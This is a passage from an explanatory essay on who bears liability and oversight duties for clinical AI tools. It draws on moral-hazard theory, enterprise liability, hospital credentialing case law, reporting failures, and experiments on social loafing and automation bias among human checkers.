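Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the general problem. Several people contribute to a joint result and share its value among themselves, but nobody can observe each person's effort. Write *x* for the value of the result, *vᵢ* for the cost to member *i* of making an effort *aᵢ*, and *sᵢ(x)* for that member's share. The best level of effort for the team is the point where a little more effort adds exactly as much value as it costs:

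∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

A self-interested member counts only their own share of the extra value, and so stops where:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if *sᵢ′(x)* = 1, meaning that each member receives a full dollar for every extra dollar the team produces. But if the shares always add up to *x*, the members together receive only one dollar for every extra dollar, so two or more members cannot each receive a full dollar.

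Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof", because a sharing rule could jump at some level of output instead of changing smoothly. A fuller proof also covers jumps. Roughly, if the result falls slightly short and nobody can tell who slacked, the rule would have to charge every member for the whole shortfall, but the charges can add up to only one shortfall.

Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to 100 percent. Someone outside the team, whom he calls the principal, can penalize everyone for a bad result and keep the difference. In the alert example, the hospital and the clinician could each pay 60 percent of the harm, with the extra 20 percent going to the state as a fine. An employer often acts as the principal for its staff, but the hospital can't fully do so here because it has its own task. Someone else, such as a court or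 a regulator, has to give it a reason to monitor.

The result assumes that efforts are hidden, that each member acts separately in their own interest, and that payments must balance. Rasmusen (1987) points out that Holmstrom's article also assumes utility is linear in money, so nobody minds risk. Real nurses care about their patients, may fear dismissal more than a deduction from their pay, and would very much mind a small chance of a ruinous award. The theory therefore doesn't predict that nurses will stop checking, but it does explain why a hospital shouldn't expect "shared responsibility" to make people careful if it only means splitting the bill.

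### Paying for a mistake and answering for it

Since 1990, NHS bodies in Britain have taken financial responsibility for negligence by their hospital staff, an arrangement called NHS indemnity. It covers compensation to patients but not a doctor's defense before a professional regulator or a criminal court, so many doctors also join a medical defense organization.

Federal hospitals in the United States work similarly. A patient injured by a doctor at a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital sues the government, and federal law makes the government the defendant in place of employees who were acting within the scope of their jobs. If the government pays and VA reviewers conclude that substandard care led to the payment, the VA can still report the doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

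A separate review of this kind is fairer than the system Peters describes for doctors in private practice. For the rest of their careers, they have to disclose even a frivolous claim whenever they apply for a license, insurance or hospital privileges. Peters quotes the doctor Elliott Perlman, who points out that applicants have to report felonies only if they were convicted, but malpractice even if they were merely accused.

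The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba shows that staff get little protection from blame when their institution pays. In February 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician, had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues. A computer failure delayed his blood test results by several hours. She also made serious mistakes, including failing to recognize how ill he was.

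In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal then suspended her from practice for a year. Her regulator, the General Medical Council, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August, ruling that the tribunal was entitled to consider the hospital's failings.

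NHS indemnity did not affect any of these proceedings. The hospital's failings affected only the severity of her professional sanction, and only seven years after the boy's death. If a hospital promises to cover its nurses' liability for AI errors, it will pay the damages, but a nurse could still lose her license.

### Whether patients become safer

The most encouraging evidence for enterprise liability comes from anesthesia. Harvard's insurance company covered the anesthesiologists at its teaching hospitals, and the company's risk managers asked the doctors why so many patients were being injured. The doctors developed new techniques and equipment, and others joined the effort. According to Peters, deaths from anesthesia fell from one in 10,000 to 20,000 patients to about one in 200,000.

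This is a good story but weak evidence. It has no comparison group, and no other specialty has reported a similar transformation. Defenders of ordinary malpractice law also claim it as a success for that system, because high premiums helped start the effort. Peters calls the Harvard arrangement enterprise liability in practice, but Sage notes that Harvard's institutions bought insurance for doctors without formally accepting liability for them. The shared insurer, which had the claims data and a reason to study them, may have mattered more than who was legally liable.

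A better test would compare hospitals that already pay for their doctors' negligence, such as VA and university hospitals, with those that don't. Peters knew of no such comparison in 2009 and thought one would be difficult because the two groups treat different kinds of patients. He himself calls the evidence "still thin".

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a cleaner comparison in the American military. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue anyone for negligence, but their family members can sue over care at the same hospitals, and everyone can sue over care at civilian ones. Some military hospitals also closed during the study, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

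*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatients by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. However, active-duty patients are unusually healthy and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so the effects might differ at other hospitals.

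The study compares liability with no liability, so it does not directly test enterprise liability. But when a family member sues over care at a military hospital, the government pays instead of the doctor. The results therefore offer some evidence that doctors change what they do even when only their employer is liable. In this case, they ordered more tests, but the researchers found no measurable benefit to patients.

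### Weaker care, less autonomy and more control

Critics worry that staff who can't be sued will be less careful. Peters replies that malpractice law barely deters individual doctors now, since insurance pays the claims and premiums don't reflect how careful a doctor is. The military results give his reply some support, but it works only for doctors whose individual liability is already a weak incentive. A hospital would still need a way to make sure doctors carry out checks that it can't easily observe, and professional discipline is an obvious candidate.

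Removing personal liability could also improve safety by making staff more willing to report errors. Peters cites surveys in which doctors who bought their own insurance were less likely to support disclosing errors than doctors whose institutions insured them. He cautions that the effect may be small, because doctors are reluctant to admit mistakes even in countries with far fewer lawsuits. Error reports would also help a hospital count the cases its alert missed.

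Doctors worry most about losing professional autonomy. Peters expects power to move from individual doctors to committees of doctors rather than to managers, because no jury would accept emergency room protocols written by executives. He thinks this would usually be an improvement, since doctors' habits vary widely for no good medical reason. His argument is less reassuring for AI, because a hospital could adopt a system that few of its doctors understand and then discourage them from departing from it, even when they have good reason to.

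Employers might also control their staff to protect themselves from lawsuits. Sage concedes that organizations facing liability might avoid good doctors who are more likely to be sued, perhaps because they treat riskier patients. The organizations would also have a more direct incentive to hide evidence of malpractice. He replies that regulators can supervise a few organizations more easily than many individual doctors, and he suggests ombudsmen and formal complaint procedures. These would also lead more injured patients to make claims, and the hospital in the example needs more claims before monitoring is worthwhile.

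Peters concedes that a negligent doctor would no longer be legally answerable to the patient they harmed, but he thinks safer care and secure compensation are worth that loss. The loss is greater for a patient who mainly wants the person responsible to explain what happened, unless the hospital or a regulator can require an explanation.

### Enterprise liability for clinical AI

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, apply the idea to AI. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within the hospital system, partly because an AI system that works well in one hospital may work badly in another. But the hospital must have access to the information it needs to adapt and monitor the system. If a developer keeps that information secret, they would shift liability to the developer.

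In the numerical example, the hospital could monitor the alert for 12,000 dollars. If the developer withheld the necessary data, monitoring might be too expensive, and making the hospital liable would then produce compensation but no monitoring. Contracts can also undermine the rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* explains that hospitals, doctors and developers can reallocate liability among themselves through indemnity clauses, and that the outcome depends on their bargaining power.

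*Common enterprise liability* goes further and treats everyone behind a clinical AI system as a single enterprise. Schweikart (2021) discussed it as one way the law might develop. A proposal from 2022 would make the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer strictly liable as a group, so the patient would not have to prove which of them was at fault. Sundholm (2025) would combine common enterprise liability with changes to how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical AI before it reaches patients.

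The proposal is clearly attractive for patients, especially when an opaque system makes it hard to show who went wrong. The members of the enterprise might not take more care, though. They would still have to divide the loss among themselves, and if they used fixed shares, they would be in the same position as Holmstrom's team, with a third member added. The proposal needs separate duties inside the enterprise, or some other way to trace a failure to the party who could have prevented it.

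English negligence law could move in a similar direction without a new form of liability. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that doctors should have a duty to use or rely on AI only where their institution has validated it and they have enough information to judge its output. This moves part of the burden of justification from the doctor to those who designed and approved the system. She also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. A court could then count a hospital's failure to record its alert's performance against it, so hospitals would be less tempted to avoid measuring that performance.

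Scholars disagree about how far to extend enterprise liability. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deploying institutions should pay for all physical injuries from AI, including medical AI, even when nobody was at fault. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that many victims already have health insurance, so strict liability would make the public pay for overlapping coverage through higher prices, and the gain in safety might not justify the expense. His objection is to liability without fault, so it applies less to a hospital that negligently fails to monitor its alert.

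Logue himself would not extend no-fault liability to AI that gives financial or legal advice. He thinks an enterprise can insure against scattered physical injuries, but not against a market crash that hurts all its clients at once. Abraham, who helped to invent the hospital proposal, now also favors different rules for different uses. In *Untangling AI Liability*, he and Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation each suit some kinds of AI harm. A law firm whose associate files an AI system's invented citations therefore can't assume that the argument for hospitals applies to it. The firm can see the associate's work before it reaches the court, and checking a citation, unlike evaluating a hospital's AI, doesn't require a year of data from every ward.

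## What hospital credentialing shows about dividing duties

*Credentialing* is how a hospital checks a clinician's qualifications, and *privileging* is how it authorizes the clinician to perform specific procedures there. Many doctors who work in American hospitals are not hospital employees, so a hospital has little direct authority over how they treat patients. But it decides who may work there and what they may do.

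### From application to withdrawal

Hospital credentialing has five steps. The clearest account of who decides what is in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (1981), which drew on testimony from hospital administrators.

1. The hospital verifies the doctor's qualifications. At a minimum, it should check her education, training, experience and license, ask colleagues she did not name as references, and find out about malpractice suits and lost privileges elsewhere. Federal law also requires it to query the National Practitioner Data Bank when she applies and every two years afterwards, as the National Practitioner Data Bank's *Hospitals* explains.
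2. A credentials committee of doctors weighs the results and recommends which procedures to allow. The hospital's governing board makes the decision. Permission can be very specific. In 1949, Mt. Sinai Hospital in Milwaukee allowed a doctor named Lester Salinsky to treat superficial cuts, amputate fingers and toes, and reset simple elbow dislocations, but refused him wider orthopedic privileges.
3. An experienced colleague, the *proctor*, supervises the doctor's first cases. The hospital decides how many.
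4. Committees of doctors review complications and complaints, which is known as peer review. The board uses their advice when it renews the doctor's privileges, usually every two or three years.
5. If the doctor's work is poor, the medical staff can recommend restricting or withdrawing her privileges. The board again has the final say, and the doctor can usually demand a hearing. The hospital may then have to tell others. Wisconsin's statute, in a 2011 version on Justia, gives hospitals 30 days to notify the state licensing board of certain losses or reductions of privileges.

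A hospital's board has to rely on doctors to judge other doctors, but it remains responsible for the result. In *Misericordia*, the court held that delegating the investigation does not relieve the board of its duty to appoint qualified doctors and keep reviewing them.

On paper, someone is responsible for every task. The hospital in the alert case did something like the second step when its committee approved the alert, but it left out the fourth.

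### How hospitals acquired a duty of their own

In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg playing college football. The doctor on emergency call at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling's toes swelled, darkened and went cold, and a stench filled the room, but the hospital never had another doctor examine him. Two weeks later he moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

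The doctor in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) settled for $40,000. The hospital argued that only a licensed individual can practice medicine, so it was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act by a physician". The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this defense and upheld a $110,000 judgment against the hospital. The court thought either of two failures could support the verdict: the nurses had not checked the leg's circulation often enough, and the hospital had neither reviewed the doctor's work nor required him to consult a specialist.

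The judges also said that a nurse should first tell the doctor about a warning he has ignored and, if he fails to act, tell the hospital authorities. A nurse who suspects that an alert is missing patients needs a similar way to reach someone who can act.

Darling's lawyers used the hospital's own bylaws and its accreditation standards as evidence. The judges let the jury use these documents as a guide to what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but not as conclusive proof of negligence. If a hospital writes a policy on monitoring AI and then ignores it, lawyers could use that policy against the hospital in the same way.

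*Misericordia* extended the hospital's duty to include choosing its doctors. In March 1973 Salinsky, the doctor whom Mt. Sinai had limited to simple procedures, applied for orthopedic privileges at Misericordia Community Hospital in Milwaukee. He wrote that no hospital had ever suspended or reduced his privileges, although Family Hospital had barred him from hip surgery two months earlier, after a report of "continued flagrant bad practices". He also claimed positions at two hospitals that had no record of him, and left the questions about malpractice insurance blank.

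Misericordia checked none of this. It had no working credentials committee, and the employee responsible for contacting Salinsky's references never did. Salinsky himself signed the approval of his appointment. In July 1975 he operated on James Johnson's hip and damaged a nerve and an artery, which left Johnson with a permanently paralyzed thigh muscle. Salinsky settled before the trial. The jury assigned 80 percent of the fault to the hospital and 20 percent to him.

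The hospital argued on appeal that Johnson had to prove it knew, or should have known, that Salinsky was incompetent. The court disagreed and required Johnson to show only that the hospital had not made a reasonable effort to find out. It treated the hospital as knowing whatever a few telephone calls would have revealed. Hospitals have less reason to avoid checking under this rule than under Pennsylvania's requirement of actual or constructive knowledge, at least as that requirement is worded.

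But the Wisconsin court measured reasonable effort by what the average hospital does. If the average hospital doesn't monitor its AI, a hospital that doesn't either might avoid liability. The Illinois judges were less willing to rely on custom. They quoted an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who warned that a whole profession may be slow to adopt new precautions. The outcome of early lawsuits over unmonitored AI may depend on which approach a court prefers.

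The patient also has to show that a proper check would have made a difference. In a Michigan case that the Wisconsin court discussed, a hospital carelessly failed to check a neurosurgeon's references but was not liable, because a reasonable investigation would have found him qualified. A patient injured after a missed alert would similarly need evidence that monitoring would have exposed the problem in time.

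### States that reject or narrow the claim

Wisconsin still applies the *Misericordia* duty and has a standard jury instruction on granting and renewing privileges, *Duty of Hospital* (Wisconsin State Law Library, 2024). When Arkansas rejected claims that a hospital breached this kind of duty in 2012, about 40 states allowed them, according to the Credentialing Resource Center, a trade publication.

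The Arkansas case was *Paulino v. QHG of Springdale*. The state's malpractice act covered only decisions about a specific patient's care, according to Horty Springer's *Paulino v. QHG of Springdale*, and a decision to grant privileges isn't about a specific patient. The court added that the state already had a peer review system to deal with competence. A hospital's decision to approve an alert isn't about a specific patient either, so a lawsuit over it might meet the same objection.

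In 2017, Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to create a separate claim for negligent credentialing. ECRI's *Credentialing* (2018) recounts that one of the court's three cases concerned a neurosurgeon with a history of depression and chemical dependence. The judges worried about the unknown effects on rural hospitals and thought patients could already sue under ordinary negligence law, according to the American Medical Association's *State high court halts new way to bring liability lawsuits*. The decision left few options for patients whose only complaint is that the hospital should never have let the doctor practice there.

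According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019), some states that recognize corporate negligence limit it to hiring and credentialing, while others impose further duties. In a state that limits it this way, the hospital might have a duty to check the nurse's qualifications but not the alert she relies on.

Secrecy can also defeat a negligent credentialing claim. Many states keep peer review records out of lawsuits so that doctors will criticize colleagues candidly. Arkansas's law covers the proceedings, minutes, records and reports of medical staff committees (Horty Springer, *Arkansas Peer Review Statute*, 2023). A patient may then have to prove, without seeing the review, that the hospital conducted it carelessly. *Negligent Credentialing as a Cause of Action* cites research finding that some states recognize the claim but effectively nullify it by protecting records in this way.

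Johnson did not have that problem, because Misericordia admitted that it had checked nothing. A hospital that held a careless review in private might be harder to sue. Peer review makes doctors answer to their colleagues, but its secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to hold the hospital accountable for the quality of the review. The same could happen with AI if hospitals treat their monitoring results as peer review records.

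### The surgeon's third robotic operation

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* is the closest credentialing case to the AI problem, because it involved a hospital, a professional and a complicated machine. Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci system, a robot that a surgeon controls remotely to operate through small incisions. In September 2008, the surgeon Scott Bildsten used the robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate.

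Bildsten had 15 years of experience and had performed 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery. He had performed only two with the robot, both under supervision. Experts testified at the trial that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

Harrison's robotics committee included Intuitive's consultants, and the hospital based its requirements entirely on the company's training program, which called for two supervised cases. The court also heard that Tacoma General Hospital required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Taylor was Bildsten's third robotic patient, so either rule would have required a more experienced surgeon to supervise the operation.

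Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. For prostate operations, it advised them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor's body mass index was 39, he had already had three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten decided against a steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Bildsten acknowledged that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

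During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery, and a second surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. Everyone except Intuitive settled before the trial. In 2013 the jury ruled for Intuitive, finding that it had not been negligent in the warnings it gave Bildsten. Taylor's widow, Josette, argued that the judge should also have told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital. An appeals court rejected her argument two to one.

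She won in the Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017). Intuitive had relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is better placed to advise them. Justice Owens, writing for the majority, held that a doctor is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital. State law requires manufacturers to provide warnings "with" a product, and the hospital was the buyer. The hospital also had its own duty to patients and needed to know the robot's risks to decide who could use it. Owens compared it to an airline, which needs the airplane's manual just as its pilots do.

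The court canceled the verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that strict liability, not negligence, should govern whether the warnings were adequate. But it allowed a future jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause" that relieved Intuitive of liability, since he had not followed the very specific warnings he received.

Justice Madsen dissented. She agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but thought only the hospital could sue over a breach. In her view, Taylor's widow was really trying to recover from Intuitive for the hospital's poor credentialing, a claim the widow had already settled. The hospital could not have delegated its duty to Intuitive in any case.

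The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, complained that the majority never explained how warning the hospital could have helped Taylor. The objection is fair, because Bildsten had the warnings and operated anyway. The best answer is that a hospital, unlike a manufacturer, can make the advice in a warning binding. Harrison could have required that patients in Bildsten's first unsupervised operations have a body mass index below 30. It is doubtful that Harrison would have done so, because it already had Intuitive's consultants on its committee and still adopted the company's minimum.

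The Washington State Hospital Association supported Intuitive in the case and argued that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but it doesn't justify leaving the user's training to the company that sold the machine.

*Taylor* may have little influence elsewhere. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, called it an outlier that courts in other states are unlikely to follow.

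### What hospitals do with a bad doctor

Salinsky's earlier career shows credentialing working. When he applied to St. Anthony's Hospital in 1970, its administrator contacted the administrator of Family Hospital, who advised caution, and St. Anthony's turned him down. This probably protected its patients, but Salinsky then found a hospital that didn't ask about him. Rejecting a dangerous doctor can send him to another hospital unless information about him follows.

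Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank partly for this reason, and it opened in September 1990. Hospitals must report to it any action over a doctor's competence or conduct that restricts privileges for more than 30 days. The federal government expected 5,000 such reports a year and the health care industry expected 10,000, according to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, but the actual number was far lower.

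| Period | Hospitals that had never reported anyone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 to December 1993 | About 75 percent | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| September 1990 to December 2007 | Almost 50 percent | Public Citizen |

The improvement between the two periods may mean little, because a hospital has many more chances to file its first report in 17 years than in three. A television station later found that only 238 of 662 hospitals in Texas had ever reported a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Two-thirds of Texas hospitals have never reported problematic physicians*.

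Some of these hospitals may have had nobody to report. Singh's *National Practitioner Data Bank* found that a hospital's size and location help explain whether it reports, and small hospitals have fewer doctors to discipline. Still, it's hard to believe that half the country's hospitals went 17 years without a doctor who deserved a month's restriction. The 30-day threshold also gives hospitals a reason to choose a shorter suspension or encourage a quiet resignation. A hospital that fails to report risks losing some legal protection for its peer review, but that risk evidently didn't persuade many of them to report.

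Hospitals with detailed rules don't always follow them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that five facilities in the veterans' health system had not started the process for deciding whether to report seven providers to state licensing boards or the National Practitioner Data Bank. Those providers could have moved to other hospitals with no warning on their records.

The most notorious recent failure involved Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who operated around Dallas from 2011 to 2013. More than 30 of his patients suffered serious injuries, and two died. Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano let him resign in 2012, after one patient became quadriplegic and another died. It did not report him to the Data Bank, and it gave him a letter saying, in effect, that it had no outstanding concerns. Dallas Medical Center then gave him temporary privileges, and within days one patient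 had died and another had permanent injuries. He kept operating elsewhere until the Texas Medical Board suspended his license in June 2013. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly patient, and he received a life sentence.

Each hospital could protect its own patients by getting rid of Duntsch. Reporting him would mainly have protected other hospitals' patients and might have provoked him to sue. Credentialing gave each hospital a duty to its own patients, but the duty to warn the next hospital had loopholes and was weakly enforced.

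All this is good evidence that hospitals have a credentialing process and often carry it out badly, but it is much weaker evidence of how many injuries the process prevents. The Data Bank figures count reports, and GAO's findings concern compliance with procedures. Lawsuits over-represent failures, because patients have no reason to sue when a hospital turns away a bad surgeon. St. Anthony's refusal of Salinsky is the kind of success that usually goes unnoticed, but one case can't show how often such refusals happen.

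Continuing review also has a statistical problem, because a hospital that looks only at one year's complications will often fail to tell an ordinary surgeon from a more dangerous one. Suppose a surgeon performs 50 operations of one kind a year, and 2 percent of such operations normally lead to a serious complication. An ordinary surgeon will have two or more complications in about a quarter of years. A surgeon with twice the normal complication rate will have one or none in about 40 percent of years.

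### Credentialing the user and approving the tool

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha et al., 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, applies credentialing to AI, suggesting that surgeons could need certification for specific tools. It argues that learning to use a new instrument mostly takes manual practice, whereas a surgeon using AI has to know how the tool tends to fail, which patients it suits and when to override it.

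Certification would also affect what surgeons tell patients. If a surgeon used an AI tool without the required certificate and did not tell the patient, she could breach her duty to obtain informed consent, even if she performed the operation properly. Hashimoto and colleagues think a yes-or-no standard would give surgeons and hospitals a benchmark they could defend in court.

That benchmark is only as good as the training behind it. Harrison had a yes-or-no standard for Bildsten, and he met it. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals look to specialty societies for guidance on training, which would make them less dependent on the seller than Harrison was. (They are writing for one of those societies, which would gain influence.)

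Certifying users would help most with misuse, such as applying a tool to the wrong kind of patient, but would do little about a tool whose accuracy has slipped. The nurse in the alert case could have passed a course on the alert's known weaknesses and still not known that it was missing more patients this year, and a certificate might even make her easier to blame.

The hospital therefore also needs to approve the tool. Hashimoto and colleagues propose an "institutional AI formulary", modeled on the list of drugs a hospital allows its doctors to prescribe. A chief health AI officer would vet each tool, monitor it and phase it out if it performed badly. Other staff would check how clinicians used it, much as hospital pharmacists check the use of drugs.

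Hospitals authorize surgeons to perform particular procedures, and they could likewise authorize AI tools for particular patients and uses. Hashimoto and colleagues want developers to build some of these limits into the software. For example, a certified clinician might get a wrong answer by using a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease for someone with ulcerative colitis, a similar but distinct disease. Software with access to the diagnosis could block that use. Intuitive had no such safeguard for its advice about body mass index and relied on Bildsten to follow it.

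The white paper does not test whether these proposals reduce harm. It also keeps the surgeon as the final decision-maker and says that its measures may not settle who is liable. But it assigns monitoring to a named officer, which the hospital in the alert case failed to do.

### No state license for AI

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that nobody expects each hospital to evaluate every doctor's competence from scratch, because hospital committees rely on state licensing agencies. No such agency exists for AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has chosen to focus on automated systems with no physician involved, which leaves out many tools that advise clinicians.

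Palmieri and colleagues think it makes little sense for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same evaluation. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are more likely to trust a seller's assurances than to run an independent test. The Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry, has proposed private laboratories to vet algorithms for hospitals. The Trump administration opposes the plan, and critics fear that dominant companies would control the laboratories.

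The comparison with doctors is persuasive, but a medical license alone has never been enough. In a Georgia case that the Wisconsin court relied on in *Misericordia*, a hospital had admitted a doctor to its staff because he was licensed and its other doctors recommended him. The Georgia courts held that this did not show reasonable care. A license sets a minimum, and the hospital still has to decide whether a doctor should perform a particular procedure.

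The local part of the job is probably larger for AI than for surgeons. A competent surgeon usually remains competent after moving to another city, while an alert can become less accurate when used on older patients. A national licensing body could examine a tool's design and test data once for everyone, which would help small hospitals a great deal, but it could not detect a change in one hospital's patients.

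### Supervised starts, continuing review and withdrawal

Supervising a tool's first cases is easier in some ways than supervising a surgeon's. A hospital can test an alert without putting patients at risk by running it for several months with its output hidden from nurses, then comparing that output with what happened to patients. But this trial can't show whether nurses will rely on the alert too much, so the hospital also needs to watch how they behave once they can see it.

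A hospital also has more cases for judging an alert than for judging a surgeon. Suppose 500 patients deteriorate in a year, and an alert normally misses 10 percent of them, or 50. If its miss rate doubles, it will miss about 100, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 15. As long as someone counts the misses, this largely removes the statistical problem that makes it hard to judge a surgeon on 50 operations.

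*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) proposed that the American Medical Association recommend regular physician-led meetings to review the outcomes of *all* patients whose care involved AI recommendations. The reviewers would then be people who understand the patients. But an alert that runs on every ward involves nearly every patient, so a weekly meeting could not examine them all carefully. It would be more realistic to count misses and then examine a sample closely.

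Withdrawing approval should be simpler for a tool than for a doctor, because it would not end anyone's career or require a hearing. The obstacles are more likely to be contracts, money already spent, and staff who depend on the tool. To overcome them, a hospital could decide before approval what miss rate would lead it to switch the alert off, and who has the authority to do it.

The next hospital would still need to hear about the problem. Federal rules require hospitals to report some deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, but many AI tools fall outside those rules. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has so far recommended only voluntary, confidential reports of AI safety problems. Even compulsory reporting to the Data Bank has worked badly, so voluntary reports may well be few.

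## Whether people check less when others share the task

If a hospital appoints someone to monitor its alert, a nurse may feel that she can watch her patients a little less closely. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. If people loaf enough on a shared check, adding a checker could leave patients less safe.

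### Two inspectors instead of one

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which stood in for a sign of cancer. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the image they inspected and for how long. Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

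In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, teammates couldn't see each other's marks. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while teams found 71 percent between them. Two independent inspectors who each found 40 percent would together find about 64 percent, so sharing the task did not make people loaf or reduce detection. Teams did raise more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per team against 1.6 per person working alone.

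In the second experiment, which had 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks from a partner Cymek had scripted. The partner seemed excellent, finding every target in the first 240 images, but then found none of the nine in the last 80. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors, who knew that a teammate would see their work. But the second inspectors found about three of the nine unmarked targets, as did people working alone. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in the number of targets found.

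An earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and a colleague found much more loafing. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's results checked far less than people working alone, but those who couldn't see them did not loaf. Cymek suspects that people loafed more than in the mammogram task because their workload was heavier, although the experiments also differed in other ways. A busy nurse who can see the output of a usually reliable AI system is in much the same position as the people who loafed most.

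### Inspecting after a machine

People may also check less carefully when they share the task with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently inspected them. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images and then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

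The two groups spent equally long searching equally large areas of the boards, and those with the robot felt just as responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot looked at the defects without really paying attention. If so, an employer couldn't detect the problem by recording how long staff spend reviewing an AI system's output. The evidence is fragile, though, because the difference between the groups would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

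Older experiments for NASA found a larger effect. Skitka's *Automation* describes 80 students performing simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed nearly four of them, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

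Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for students without it. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of mistake but caused more of another.

Students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. *Check the box!*, which concerns AI in hiring, similarly suggests that people over-rely on an automated system because they unconsciously hand responsibility to it, much as they do to a co-worker. Studies cited in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that people also reduce their effort when an AI system's predictions are confident.

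Skitka then compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Missed events | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second person | No effect | No effect |
| Showing the word "Verify" with each instruction | No effect | No effect |
| Telling students they must verify | No effect | No clear effect |
| Teaching students about both kinds of error | No effect | Fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six |

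The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them, but co-workers in real jobs have other work too. None of the remedies in the table helped people notice an event that the aid had missed. The nurse needed to do that, so the results are discouraging for the hospital.

### How much protection a second check adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and that their misses are independent. Of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100, and the second misses 10 percent of those. Only 10 errors get past both, a combined miss rate of 1 percent:

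0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose that the second checker looks at only half the cases. They miss every error in the half they skip and 10 percent of errors in the other half, so they miss 55 percent overall:

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

The combined miss rate rises from 1 percent to 5.5 percent. A change in the first checker's behavior can make it worse still.

| Situation | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
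|---|---|
| One careful checker | 100 |
| Two independent checkers, both checking every case | 10 |
| The second checks only half the cases | 55 |
| The second checks half, and the first relaxes and misses 20 percent | 110 |
| Both check every case but struggle with the same ones | 50 |

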